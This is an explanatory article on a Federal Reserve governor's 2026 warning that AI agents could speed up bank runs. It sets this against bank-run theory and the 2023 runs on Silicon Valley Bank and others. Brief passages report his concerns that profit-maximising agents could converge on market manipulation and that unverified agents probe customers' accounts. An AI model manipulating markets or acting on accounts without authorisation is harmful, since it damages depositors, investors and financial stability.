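# The Federal Reserve warning of November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs

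## What is a bank run, and what does an AI agent have to do with one?

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because each fears that the bank will fail or that others will withdraw first. Runs happened regularly in the United States until the 1930s and are much rarer now, though sudden withdrawals helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), warned that AI agents could speed up a run by moving customers' deposits automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). His warning builds on an older economic theory that explains why depositors may run even on a healthy bank.

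### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

Customers can withdraw an ordinary deposit whenever they like, but the bank has put most of the money into loans and bonds. A homeowner with a thirty-year mortgage does not have to repay early if the bank's depositors become nervous. This causes no harm on a normal day, because some customers deposit money while others withdraw it, and a modest stock of cash covers the difference.

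A bank can be solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than it owes, and still be illiquid, meaning it cannot turn those assets into cash straight away without a large loss. This distinction is central to Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*.

A hypothetical bank has $100bn of deposits and $8bn of equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It holds this $108bn as $20bn of cash and $88bn of loans and bonds. Ignoring interest, the bank will get the full $88bn back if it holds the loans and bonds until they are repaid. If it has to sell them in a hurry, which economists call a fire sale, buyers will pay 80 cents on the dollar.

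The bank can pay the first $20bn of withdrawals from cash without a loss. After that it must sell assets for 80 cents per dollar of value, so it loses 25 cents for every dollar it raises. Its $8bn of equity can absorb that loss on up to $32bn of proceeds. Together with the $20bn of cash, that lets depositors withdraw $52bn before those who stay begin to lose money. At that point the bank has sold $40bn of assets to raise $32bn, and its remaining $48bn of loans and bonds equals the $48bn it still owes depositors.

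| Total withdrawals | Assets sold in the fire sale | Loans and bonds left | Deposits still owed | What those who stay can get per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | none | $88bn | $80bn | 100 cents |
| $40bn | $25bn | $63bn | $60bn | 100 cents |
| $52bn | $40bn | $48bn | $48bn | 100 cents |
| $60bn | $50bn | $38bn | $40bn | 95 cents |
| $80bn | $75bn | $13bn | $20bn | 65 cents |
| $90.4bn | $88bn | none | $9.6bn | nothing |

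Banks pay withdrawals in full, in the order they arrive, so the people at the back of the queue bear the whole loss. If every customer of the invented bank asks for their money, it can pay the first $90.4bn in full and has nothing left for the last $9.6bn.

A depositor who expects withdrawals to stop short of $52bn has no reason to leave, because their money would be safe where it is. If they expect withdrawals to go past $52bn, they would avoid a loss by leaving early. The bank's loans are the same in both cases, and only the depositor's guess about the other customers has changed.

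If the bank could sell its assets for more than about 91 cents rather than 80, it could repay the entire $100bn, and no depositor would need to worry about the others withdrawing. Such prices are low partly because the bank has to sell quickly. Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024), in *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, point out that a bank losing deposits slowly can look for other funding or sell assets, while fast withdrawals can make it fail before it finds replacement funding.

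### The Diamond-Dybvig model

The standard mathematical account of bank runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). The model has three dates. On the first, people deposit their money in a bank, which invests it. On the second, each depositor learns privately whether she needs the money now or can wait. The investment grows if the bank holds it until the third date, but returns only the original stake if the bank cashes it in on the second. The bank offers people who withdraw early somewhat more than their stake, and pays for this by giving those who wait somewhat less than the full return. In effect, it insures its customers against needing their money before the investment pays off.

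Diamond, one of the two economists, later gave a numerical example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007). He imagines 100 depositors with $1 each and an investment that doubles if left until the end. Twenty-five of them will turn out to need their money early. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws on the middle date. If only those 25 do so, it liquidates $32 of its $100, the remaining $68 grows to $136, and each of the 75 patient depositors collects about $1.81. That is more than $1.28, so they wait. But if all 100 expect everyone else to withdraw, they will all withdraw too, because the money will run out before the 79th person has her full $1.28 and anyone who waits will get nothing. A patient depositor will withdraw early if she expects more than 56.25 percent of the deposits to go, a threshold that corresponds to the $52bn in the example above.

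Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by changing course alone. Each is also self-fulfilling, because a depositor's best choice is to do what they expect the others to do. A run is possible whenever the face value of the deposits exceeds what the bank would get by selling all its assets at once ($100bn against $90.4bn for the invented bank). A bank could rule out runs by promising people who withdraw early no more than they put in. Diamond and Dybvig show that such a bank would be useless, since its customers would do equally well holding the investment themselves.

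The model does not determine which of the two outcomes will happen. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that depositors could run because of a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a pessimistic government forecast, or even sunspots, if people took them as a sign. Diamond adds that the trigger has to be something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen, because moving them all from calm to panic takes a large change of belief. A newspaper story that the bank is doing badly can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they expect other readers to act on it.

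In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) complain that a supervisor can neither measure a sunspot nor include one in a stress test. Models that followed the sunspot theory assume that each depositor has slightly inaccurate private information about the bank's condition, which yields a single outcome and a probability of a run. Rajan and Ruaño accept this as progress, but they doubt that anyone can check the assumptions about who knows what, on which the probability depends.

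Historically, purely self-fulfilling runs also seem to have caused banks to fail less often than theory suggests. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks suffered runs, usually after bad news about the economy or other banks, but seldom failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of runs ended in failure. The economists also identified 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, the closest historical match to a Diamond-Dybvig panic. Only 11 percent of those ended in failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator at the time, attributed fewer than 2 percent of bank failures between 1863 and 1937 to runs, according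 to a Richmond Fed research summary.

So the invented bank, with its sound loans, would probably have survived. Its owners might have put in more money, or another bank might have lent to it. Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026) mentions a "truckload of cash" delivered to reassure depositors, and banks that used rules requiring 30 or 60 days' notice before a customer could withdraw a savings deposit. These defences worked, but most needed time, so the historical record offers only limited reassurance about a run that moves at the speed of software.

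### How governments remove the reason to run

Deposit insurance removes a depositor's reason to worry about what other depositors will do, because the government will repay her either way. Diamond and Dybvig prove that in their model, insured depositors who can wait have no reason to withdraw early, however many others they expect to withdraw, so the only remaining outcome is the good one, without a run. When the number of people who really need their money early is predictable, the guarantee costs nothing because no run starts. Diamond and Dybvig think a government is the natural provider, since it can raise taxes to honour the guarantee, while a private insurer could run short.

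The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, insures up to $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank, for each category of account ownership, according to the FDIC's *Your Insured Deposits*. Coverage is automatic, and the FDIC adds together all the accounts a person holds in the same category at the same bank. Someone with $200,000 in checking and $150,000 in savings, both in her own name at one bank, therefore has $100,000 uninsured. If she moves the savings to another insured bank, all of her money is covered. A company that keeps $10 million in a single account for wages and suppliers has $9.75 million uninsured.

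Uninsured depositors still face the old calculation, and whether they can make a bank fail on their own depends on how much of its money they hold. If $40bn of the invented bank's deposits are uninsured, all of that money can leave and the bank can still pay everyone else, because $40bn is below the $52bn threshold. If $70bn are uninsured, those depositors can push the bank past the threshold even if no insured customer withdraws, and each of them knows that the others could do this.

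Central bank lending lets a bank avoid a fire sale. The Federal Reserve's discount window is a standing facility that lends to banks against collateral, which is property the lender may keep if the borrower does not repay. Facing $52bn of withdrawals, the invented bank could borrow $32bn at the window instead of selling $40bn of assets to raise that amount. It would keep its loans and repay the Federal Reserve as they came due. It would pay interest on the borrowing but avoid the $8bn loss. Depositors who are confident that the bank can borrow have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

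Confidence that a central bank will lend is less solid than an insurance guarantee, because the central bank usually has some choice. Diamond and Dybvig observe that doubts about its willingness to lend can be enough to start a run. Their example is the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent little through its discount window. But if a central bank had to rescue every bank short of cash, bankers would take bigger risks, knowing that help was coming.

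A bank can also stop paying out for a while. In the model, a credible promise to suspend withdrawals after they reach a certain volume prevents the run, because patient depositors know that enough will be left for them. In practice, nobody can be sure how many customers need their money on a given day, and a bank that suspends withdrawals turns away people with rent to pay.

### What an AI agent adds

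All of these arguments concern a depositor who decides to withdraw her money and then has to do it herself. An AI agent could make the withdrawal for her and take over part of the decision too.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as transferring money, without asking at every step. A chatbot that only answers questions can answer a customer who asks whether her bank looks shaky, but she still has to move the money herself. A fixed automatic transfer moves money without any judgement, so it would put $500 into savings on the first of the month even if there was bad news about the bank that morning. An agent with access to her account could read the news, conclude that the bank was in trouble, choose another bank and send the money there.

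Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, makes a similar distinction in *Agents of change* (2026) between generative AI, which creates content on request, and agentic AI, which can carry out a sequence of actions on its own. She said in June 2026 that, in shopping and payments, people had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and carried out the transactions themselves.

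The important feature of AI agents for bank runs is the standing instruction, an order that a customer gives an agent in advance and that the agent carries out when a condition is met. An example is "Move my money if the bank looks unsafe." A conventional automatic transfer could not follow this instruction, because somebody or something has to decide what "unsafe" means. In 2024, Krogstrup and colleagues foresaw software that would immediately shift deposits between banks according to criteria the customer had chosen, including the interest rate and the perceived safety of the bank. Either criterion can lead an agent to move money out of the same bank on the same afternoon. Moving deposits to earn more interest, with no fear that the bank will fail, is called rate-driven switching and is not a run, although it can still hurt the bank.

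A standing instruction also changes when the depositor decides. In Diamond's account, each person sees the alarming news, wonders how others will react, and then decides. A customer with a standing instruction has already decided, perhaps months earlier and in a calm mood. If many customers have given similar instructions, one piece of news could trigger them all at once. Economists use the term herding for many actors making the same move at once, either because they copy one another or because they reason alike from the same information. Breeden raises the possibility that AI agents trading in financial markets could herd, amplifying price swings if they respond similarly to the same trigger.

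Suppose that agents are able and authorised to move $60bn of the invented bank's deposits, all of it uninsured and under instructions like the one above. If they all interpreted a single trigger the same way, withdrawals would pass $52bn before any human depositor had acted. If the agents managed only $30bn, their withdrawals alone could not reach $52bn, but other customers would need to withdraw just $22bn more.

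## What exactly did the Federal Reserve official say?

Barr spoke in Milan at the International Conference on AI in Finance, an annual meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science society. He noted at the start of *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026) that it was his fourth speech exclusively about AI in a year. Bank runs were one of many risks he covered. The core of his warning about them is two sentences long, and Charles (2026) quoted both in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, written for the news site Townhall.

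### The two sentences on deposits

Barr began by saying that AI agents "may accelerate deposit outflows during stress periods". Deposit outflows include money moved by customers seeking a better interest rate as well as by frightened ones. The mention of stress limits the claim to times when a bank or the banking system is already in difficulty. Barr did not say that agents would start a run on a bank nobody was worried about, although some of the coverage went that far. Charles reproduces a post about a CoinDesk story in which agents "could trigger bank runs in minutes". Bloomberg wrote that agents could "speed" stampedes out of banks, which is closer to Barr's own words.

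In the Diamond-Dybvig model, faster withdrawals trigger a run only if they also change what depositors expect of one another. They can still make a run more dangerous, because a bank that would have survived a run spread over a week might fail if the same withdrawals came in one afternoon. Fast agents may also change expectations. A depositor who knows that other customers have them may withdraw her money on milder bad news than before, because she can no longer count on having time to watch what the others do.

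Barr continued that customers once had to carry out transfers themselves, whereas an agent could "instantaneously detect yield differentials or stability signals". A yield differential is a gap between the interest rates two banks pay. If one bank pays 0.5 percent and another 4.5 percent, a customer with $100,000 gives up $4,000 a year by staying at the first. Leaving for that reason is rate-driven switching. Barr did not define a stability signal in the passage. It could be a falling share price, a credit rating cut or a rumour on social media, and these are not equally good evidence that a bank is in trouble.

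He mentioned the two triggers together, but they give depositors very different reasons to hurry. The customer in the interest-rate example loses about $11 for each day she waits. An uninsured depositor with the same $100,000 at the invented bank in the previous section could lose $35,000 if her money is still there after $80bn has left. People who move for interest can therefore take their time, and usually do. An agent, however, may move the money as soon as its condition is met, even for a gain too small for its owner to bother with. But if a troubled bank raises its rate to keep deposits, agents that look only at the rate might even bring money in.

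An agent that detected one of these things could "autonomously move funds at high speed". This would require a customer who has given the agent authority over the account and a payment system that allows transfers at that speed, and Barr assumes both.

The speech made headlines for its time scale. Barr spoke of agents "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". Charles read this as a warning that agents could speed runs up until they last only minutes. That is the more natural reading, though the phrase could also mean that runs already take minutes and agents would make them faster still. Barr gave no calculation to support the claim. Roughly, for $52bn to leave the invented bank in ten minutes, customers would have to withdraw about $87 million every second, or some 350 transfers a second at $250,000 each.

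A run of that kind would end up, in Barr's words, "overwhelming traditional liquidity management and regulatory intervention timelines". Liquidity management is how a bank makes sure it can pay, by keeping enough cash, arranging loans and deciding which securities to sell. Regulatory intervention is what the authorities do, such as lending to the bank, guaranteeing its deposits or closing it. The word "timelines" matters because a bank can have enough resources but get them too late. The invented bank could borrow $32bn from the Federal Reserve and avoid a fire sale, but in a steady ten-minute run its $20bn of cash would last less than four minutes, and the loan would have to arrive before then.

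In this account, agents could speed up a bank run without malfunctioning or being taken over by a criminal. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes them as legitimate agents acting for retail customers. Barr treated unverified agents as a separate problem, saying that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not confirm who had sent them. The headline on Charles's story comes from that part of the speech but overstates it, since Barr described attempts that banks could not verify and did not say that the agents had got in.

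The mention of retail customers also weakens the warning somewhat. Deposit insurance covers most households in full, so they have little to fear from a bank's failure. Their agents could still move their money to get a higher rate, or because a crude instruction ignored insurance. But the depositors with a strong reason to run are largely companies with uninsured money, and an agent working for a company treasurer could move as much in one transfer as thousands of households hold.

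Barr hedged throughout, with "may", "could" and "potentially". He offered no probability, and no estimate of how much money agents can already move.

### The other risks in the speech

EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Barr put AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at more than $3 trillion, including energy contracts, long leases on data centres and promises to cover the resale value of assets. This is a maximum nominal value, the most the companies could owe, and they would not all have to pay in full. The seven largest AI firms were also on course to have more than $800bn of ordinary debt by the end of the year.

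Barr compared this borrowing with the telecommunications boom that began in 1995, and said that the large cloud companies' borrowing had not yet passed the totals from that period. He also said that cloud companies and chip makers had invested more than $100bn in AI developers and start-ups, which used the money to buy computing services and chips from the same investors. Those start-ups will eventually need paying customers to replace the money from their suppliers.

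He was fairly calm about the direct losses. The debt behind the boom was still limited, he said, and the largest banks had strong capital, meaning plenty of their owners' money to absorb losses. He worried more about hedge funds, investment funds that often borrow heavily. A sharp fall in the value of AI investments could force them to sell assets quickly, which would push prices down and lead to more selling.

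A fall like that could produce the "stress period" in which Barr expected agents to speed up withdrawals. If hedge funds sell off the same kinds of bonds that a bank holds, the bank gets less when it sells its own. At 92 cents on the dollar, the hypothetical bank could repay every depositor, but at 90 cents it could not. Its depositors would then have a reason to watch one another, and their agents would have a reason to withdraw their money.

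Barr was concerned that traders who rely on a small group of AI models, trained on overlapping data, might react to news in the same way, and that a flaw the models share, or false information fed to them, could disrupt a whole market. EconoTimes reports that he also said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. In his two sentences about deposits, Barr focused on the speed of agents and did not mention agents reasoning alike or say how many customers already let an agent move their money.

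Barr also warned that self-learning trading algorithms could manipulate markets, and that rogue agents or attackers using AI could exploit weak points in the financial system's software. He raised concerns about biased lending too. Reuters quotes him as saying that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". This problem also affects deposits, because customers who tell an agent to move their money if the bank looks unsafe cannot be sure how it will interpret the instruction. Barr also saw benefits, including wider access to financial services and higher productivity.

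### One governor's view

A speech by one governor does not commit the Federal Reserve, though headlines often use shorthand such as EconoTimes's "Fed Warns". The Board of Governors has seven seats, and its members write their own speeches and often disagree in them. In the first footnote to his February 2025 speech on AI, Barr states that the views are his own and "not necessarily those of my colleagues". The Milan speech also has a footnote at its opening thanks, where governors customarily put this disclaimer.

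Barr knows the subject better than most of his colleagues. Until February 2025 he was the Board's vice chair for supervision, the official who leads its oversight of banks, including when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reports that he gave up the post to avoid a dispute over it and planned to stay on as an ordinary governor. Michelle Bowman, whom the magazine named as a possible successor, had openly criticised some of his policies. When Barr spoke in Milan, he was no longer the official who would lead any response by the Board's supervisors.

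Other central bankers speaking about AI at the time had different priorities. A few hours after the speech, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, was due to open a conference in San Francisco on what AI means for productivity, jobs and the wider economy. An EconoTimes article covered both Barr and Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, who talked about the funding of AI companies, banks' dependence on a few technology suppliers, and cyberattacks. The risk of agents emptying bank accounts appears only in the article's section on Barr.

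### The survey in the Financial Stability Report

On 13 November, three days before the speech, the Board published its Financial Stability Report, a twice-yearly review of weak points in the financial system. The report is an official Board publication, unlike a governor's speech. In its survey of outside contacts, 87 percent named AI as a salient risk, up from 50 percent in May.

The 87 percent figure is the share of respondents who listed AI as a risk, not an estimate by them or the Federal Reserve of how likely a crisis is. A respondent who sees a 2 percent chance of an AI-driven crisis counts as much as one who thinks it more likely than not. The rise from May does show that many more respondents had begun to worry about AI, or at least to think it worth mentioning.

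Reuters lists the concerns behind the 87 percent figure as cyberattacks, complicated AI financing, and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would drag down the stock market. Bank runs are not on that list. Reuters then writes that Barr expanded on some of these concerns and "piled on several more", and includes agents speeding up bank runs among the risks he discussed. The 87 percent figure is therefore no evidence that financial professionals share his concern about deposits. Barr did take his figures on AI debt from the Board's report, but his warning about deposits has no published Board estimate behind it.

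### Earlier versions of the warning

The article that Krogstrup and colleagues published in March 2024, more than two years earlier, already described most of the mechanism in Barr's two sentences.

Barr discussed the risks of AI in trading before he turned to deposits. On 18 February 2025, ten days before he was to leave the supervision post, he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. His speech, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), set out two hypothetical futures for the technology. According to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Barr sounds off on risks from AI's speed*, he said that the features that make AI attractive, such as its speed and ability to act automatically, also make it risky. He expected generative AI to encourage herding, and thought that agents told to maximise profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", feeding bubbles and crashes. He also thought that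 firms outside the banking system might adopt AI faster and take more risks with it, moving activity to where regulators have less visibility. The agents in that speech were investing money, and the danger was to market prices. In Milan he applied the same point about speed to customers' bank accounts.

By November 2025 AI had become a regular subject at the Federal Reserve. At a fintech festival in Singapore, Barr (2025) counted at least seven speeches by governors in the previous year with "AI" in the title. The law firm Orrick (2025) summarised his speech there as a call to adopt AI while managing its risks, including bias, market manipulation and danger to the whole financial system. Nine days later another governor, Lisa Cook, discussed generative AI in trading as a longer-term issue and said it could both increase and decrease financial stability (Federal Reserve, 2025). Neither the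 AI risks in Orrick's summary nor the topics Cook listed at the start of her speech include deposits.

The link between AI agents and deposits was raised in Congress before Barr discussed it in Milan. Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in testimony in December 2025, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised it in June 2026. At the end of that month, Breeden told central bankers at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal, that AI agents were changing payments as well as markets and cyber risk.

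On 1 October, more than six weeks before the Milan speech, the trade newspaper American Banker published Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, which examined whether Meta's Muse or another agent could sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. Crosman did not expect this to happen soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Inertia is a serious objection to a warning about retail customers. Many people leave savings for years in accounts that pay almost nothing, and someone who has never bothered to switch banks may not bother to set up an agent to do it. The objection would be much weaker if agents managed savings by default, because customers would then have to make an effort to stop them.

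Barr's own contribution was mostly to bring existing points together and lend them his authority as a sitting governor who had run the Federal Reserve's bank supervision during the failures of March 2023. He presented agent-driven withdrawals as a problem for the authorities as well as for banks, and discussed them alongside reports from major banks that agents were already turning up at customers' accounts.

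## How fast did deposits leave in March 2023, and why?

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. On Thursday 9 March 2023 its customers asked to withdraw $42bn, about a quarter of the $165bn they had there that morning, and regulators closed the bank the next day. No large American bank had lost deposits so quickly before. Economists still disagree about why the run was so fast, and particularly about how much technology contributed.

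### From the announcement to the closure

Silicon Valley Bank's trouble became public at 4:06 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 8 March, according to the timeline in *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025). The bank announced that it had lost more deposits than it had forecast, had sold $24bn of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn, and wanted to raise $2.25bn in capital. It had a conditional promise of only $500m. Readers could infer that the bank was deteriorating quickly, or that investors had seen its confidential figures and declined to invest, and both were true.

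At 4:30 p.m. Silvergate, a much smaller Californian bank for crypto firms, announced that it was voluntarily shutting down. The timing was unlucky for Silicon Valley Bank because the financial press had already linked the two banks. Later that night the rating agency Moody's downgraded Silicon Valley Bank.

On Thursday customers asked to withdraw $42bn, and by the end of the day the bank expected to lose more than $100bn in deposits on Friday. Regulators closed it at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time on Friday, shortly before it would have opened in California and less than 44 hours after the announcement.

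Two other banks lost a large share of their deposits that Friday. Customers withdrew $18.6bn, or 20 percent of deposits, from Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed on Sunday. First Republic, in San Francisco, had gained deposits on Thursday but lost $25bn on Friday, 14 percent of its total, and another $40bn on Monday.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), Jonathan Rose, a Federal Reserve economist and historian, compared these runs with the worst American ones since the Great Depression. The table shows his figures.

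| Bank | Start of run | Deposits insured | Deposits withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% (of all funding) | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | late 2022 | 11% | 52% | possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
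| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more due the next business day | 1 day |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | about 7 to 14 days |

Washington Mutual lost about 0.8 percent of its deposits per business day, so Silicon Valley Bank's run was about thirty times faster. It was still slow compared with what Barr described. If the $42bn left evenly over a ten-hour day, the bank lost about $1.2 million a second. The hypothetical bank in the previous section would lose $87 million a second in its ten-minute run.

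Silicon Valley Bank had also been losing deposits for months before the run. Kelly and Rose calculate that it lost $25bn over the last three quarters of 2022 and another $10bn by 8 March 2023, as start-ups spent their cash and struggled to raise more. By comparison, Washington Mutual had lost less than 5 percent of its deposits in the year before its run.

### Losses on bonds

Silicon Valley Bank held many long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because buyers can get a better return on new ones. For example, a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year on $100 is worth about $76 once new bonds pay $4.50. A bank that keeps the bond for the full ten years gets its $100 back, so it takes the loss only if it has to sell early.

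At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's paper losses on securities equalled 104 percent of its tier 1 capital, the core of the owners' stake, according to the FDIC (2024). The bank got a low price for its securities because interest rates had risen, unlike the invented bank in the first section, which got a poor price because it had to sell in a hurry. An extra week to find buyers would have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank.

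The losses were already known, however. Across the banking system they had peaked six months earlier, and Silicon Valley Bank's own had been shrinking. According to an internal Federal Reserve presentation cited by Kelly and Rose, 722 banks had paper losses above half of their tier 1 capital. Signature failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, even though its losses on securities and loans came to only 27 percent of its equity, against an industry average of about 65 percent.

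Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, looked for runs across the banking system using confidential records of every transfer between banks on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large payments. For each of 663 banks they computed a daily score, z = (n − μ)/σ, where n is the net amount the bank received that day, μ is its average over the previous year and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amount usually varies. They counted a score below −5 as a run. If a bank's payments normally balance and σ is about $50 million, a run would be a net outflow of more than $250 million in a day.

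By this measure, 22 banks had a run between 9 and 14 March, ten times as many as failed. Paper losses on bonds did not significantly predict which banks had runs. A high share of uninsured deposits did, though modestly. A bank whose share was one standard deviation above average was about 2 percentage points more likely to have a run, against a base rate of 3.5 percent. Nine of the 22 banks were not in the worst tenth for cash, capital, uninsured deposits or bond losses. Another 37 banks were in the worst tenth on at least two of those measures but had no run.

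Cipriani and colleagues conclude that much of what remains is a "sunspot" outcome, in Diamond and Dybvig's sense of a run that starts because depositors expect one. They find that 7.5 percent of banks with publicly traded shares had a run, compared with 1 percent of private banks, perhaps because a falling share price is a signal that all depositors can see.

Kelly and Rose think the missing factor is the business model. The six worst-hit banks all depended on crypto or venture capital, two industries that had been shrinking since 2022, and depositors doubted that banks built around them had a future. This explanation fits Signature much better than bond losses do. But Kelly and Rose are explaining six banks after the event. Because the names of the 22 are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the others had the same business model. Bond losses also remain relevant to Silicon Valley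 Bank, which alarmed its customers by selling bonds at a loss.

### Who withdrew the money

About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, roughly twice the industry average. In May 2026, FDIC staff published *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC 2026), which uses deposit and wire records to show which customers left the three large banks that failed.

The biggest customers led the runs. Banking Dive reports that the FDIC's threshold for a "top depositor" was $49 million at Silicon Valley Bank, $16 million at Signature and $6 million at First Republic. These customers were about 0.5 percent of depositors but held 39 to 62 percent of deposits. About three-quarters of them joined the run at Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, as did 65 percent at Signature.

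Households with fully insured deposits mostly stayed, and their balances at Silicon Valley Bank grew, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. But the largest depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were more likely to run than smaller ones even after FDIC staff accounted for how much of each customer's money was uninsured, so insurance was only part of the explanation. Many of them also emptied the accounts they used for day-to-day business, which are normally hard for a company to move.

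The payments data also suggest that large withdrawals drove the runs. Cipriani and colleagues found that on the days of their runs, banks sent out more than three times the usual amount of money but made only about 20 percent more payments. They also saw almost no sign of a run in the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries wages, bills and most household transfers between banks. They had data for only about 60 percent of that network by value, so they may have missed some household withdrawals, but they are unlikely to have missed a large wave. At Signature, the entire first day's run consisted of 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million.

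A high share of uninsured deposits does not by itself explain the speed. Continental Illinois had almost as high a share in 1984, but its run took ten days.

Rose attributes the difference to the depositors of 2023 knowing one another. Continental's large creditors came from many parts of the economy, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's customers often shared the same venture capital backers, who advised them to withdraw, and messaged one another during the run. Crypto firms at Signature and Silvergate used the banks' own networks to pay each other in real time, so they were used to moving money instantly. At Silvergate, they could probably also notice when a trading partner stopped using the network.

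This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of seven banks and accounts of what people did. Kelly and Rose, writing two years later, give it a smaller role. They think the connected customers helped start the runs, and that other large depositors then left about as fast.

### Social media

Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said that an overwhelming run "spurred by social media" could endanger even a bank with strong capital and liquidity (quoted in Axios, *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds*, 2023). In the paper Axios covered, *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) sorted banks by how much attention they had received on Twitter before the run. During the run, the top third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the rest, a gap that bond losses and uninsured deposits could not explain. Banks with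 more Twitter exposure also tended to lose more uninsured deposits that quarter.

The effect on deposits was small. Kelly and Rose cite an estimate from the same research that a one-standard-deviation rise in a combined measure of Twitter exposure, bond losses and uninsured deposits was associated with an extra outflow of 2.1 percent of uninsured deposits over the quarter. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank lost 25 percent of all its deposits in a day. Share prices are also a poor guide to withdrawals. Cipriani and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 percent over the four days had a run.

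Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that tweets containing the bank's stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March. Tweets using its name followed about two and a half hours later. The earlier tweets presumably came from investors, who are more likely to use a ticker. But Bloomberg News, quoted by Kelly and Rose, reported that WhatsApp groups, emails and texts were full of worry about the bank well before Twitter was.

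Depositors have a reason to keep such worries private, because whoever withdraws first is safest. The Wall Street Journal reported that some venture capitalists discussed holding back their warnings to start-ups until they had moved their own, larger balances. Researchers can count tweets but not private messages, so the Twitter results may partly reflect how much people were talking elsewhere. The results are better evidence that news spread between depositors than that Twitter in particular determined how fast they withdrew.

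### Apps and wire transfers

The FDIC's staff found that the vast majority of the money left by wire. Most of it did not leave through banking apps, which usually limit withdrawals to thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day, according to Kelly and Rose. Those limits make the apps little use to a company with $10 million to move.

In his St. Louis Fed essay, Rose reports that by 1977 a bank could already send a wire transfer through a computer link to the Federal Reserve in "only a few minutes". Continental Illinois sold its corporate customers software for moving money from their own terminals, and an FDIC official described its 1984 run as lightning fast. Rose estimates that later technology could speed up withdrawals by hours, or by a day or two, mainly for households and small businesses. That is far too little to shorten a run like Washington Mutual's from sixteen days to one.

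Kelly and Rose also examine five crypto companies that suffered runs in 2022, including Celsius and FTX. Customers of these companies had no deposit insurance, dealt with them online, mostly through apps, and talked about them constantly on Twitter. The runs lasted ten days on average and took about 21 percent of the funds, though they should have been the fastest of all if technology set the pace. The comparison is loose because a crypto company can freeze withdrawals, as FTX did, which cuts the run short.

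Other studies leave some role for digital banking. Kelly and Rose cite Benmelech, Yang and Zator, who found that banks with few branches for their size lost more uninsured deposits in early 2023. Having few branches is a rough sign that a bank relied on online customers. A one-standard-deviation difference in branches for a bank's size went with an extra loss of 4.4 percent. Kelly and Rose also cite Koont, Santos and Zingales, who found that banks with apps lose more deposits when interest rates rise. Koont and colleagues call this rate-driven switching a "digital bank walk".

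### Why borrowing did not save the bank

Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral at the discount window in advance, and it could not move securities there quickly enough from the institutions holding them. After the FDIC took over the bank, its successor borrowed $126.5bn at the window in two weeks, some of it without full collateral, according to Kelly and Rose. The Federal Reserve could therefore lend as much as was needed, but the original bank had not done the paperwork and transfers beforehand.

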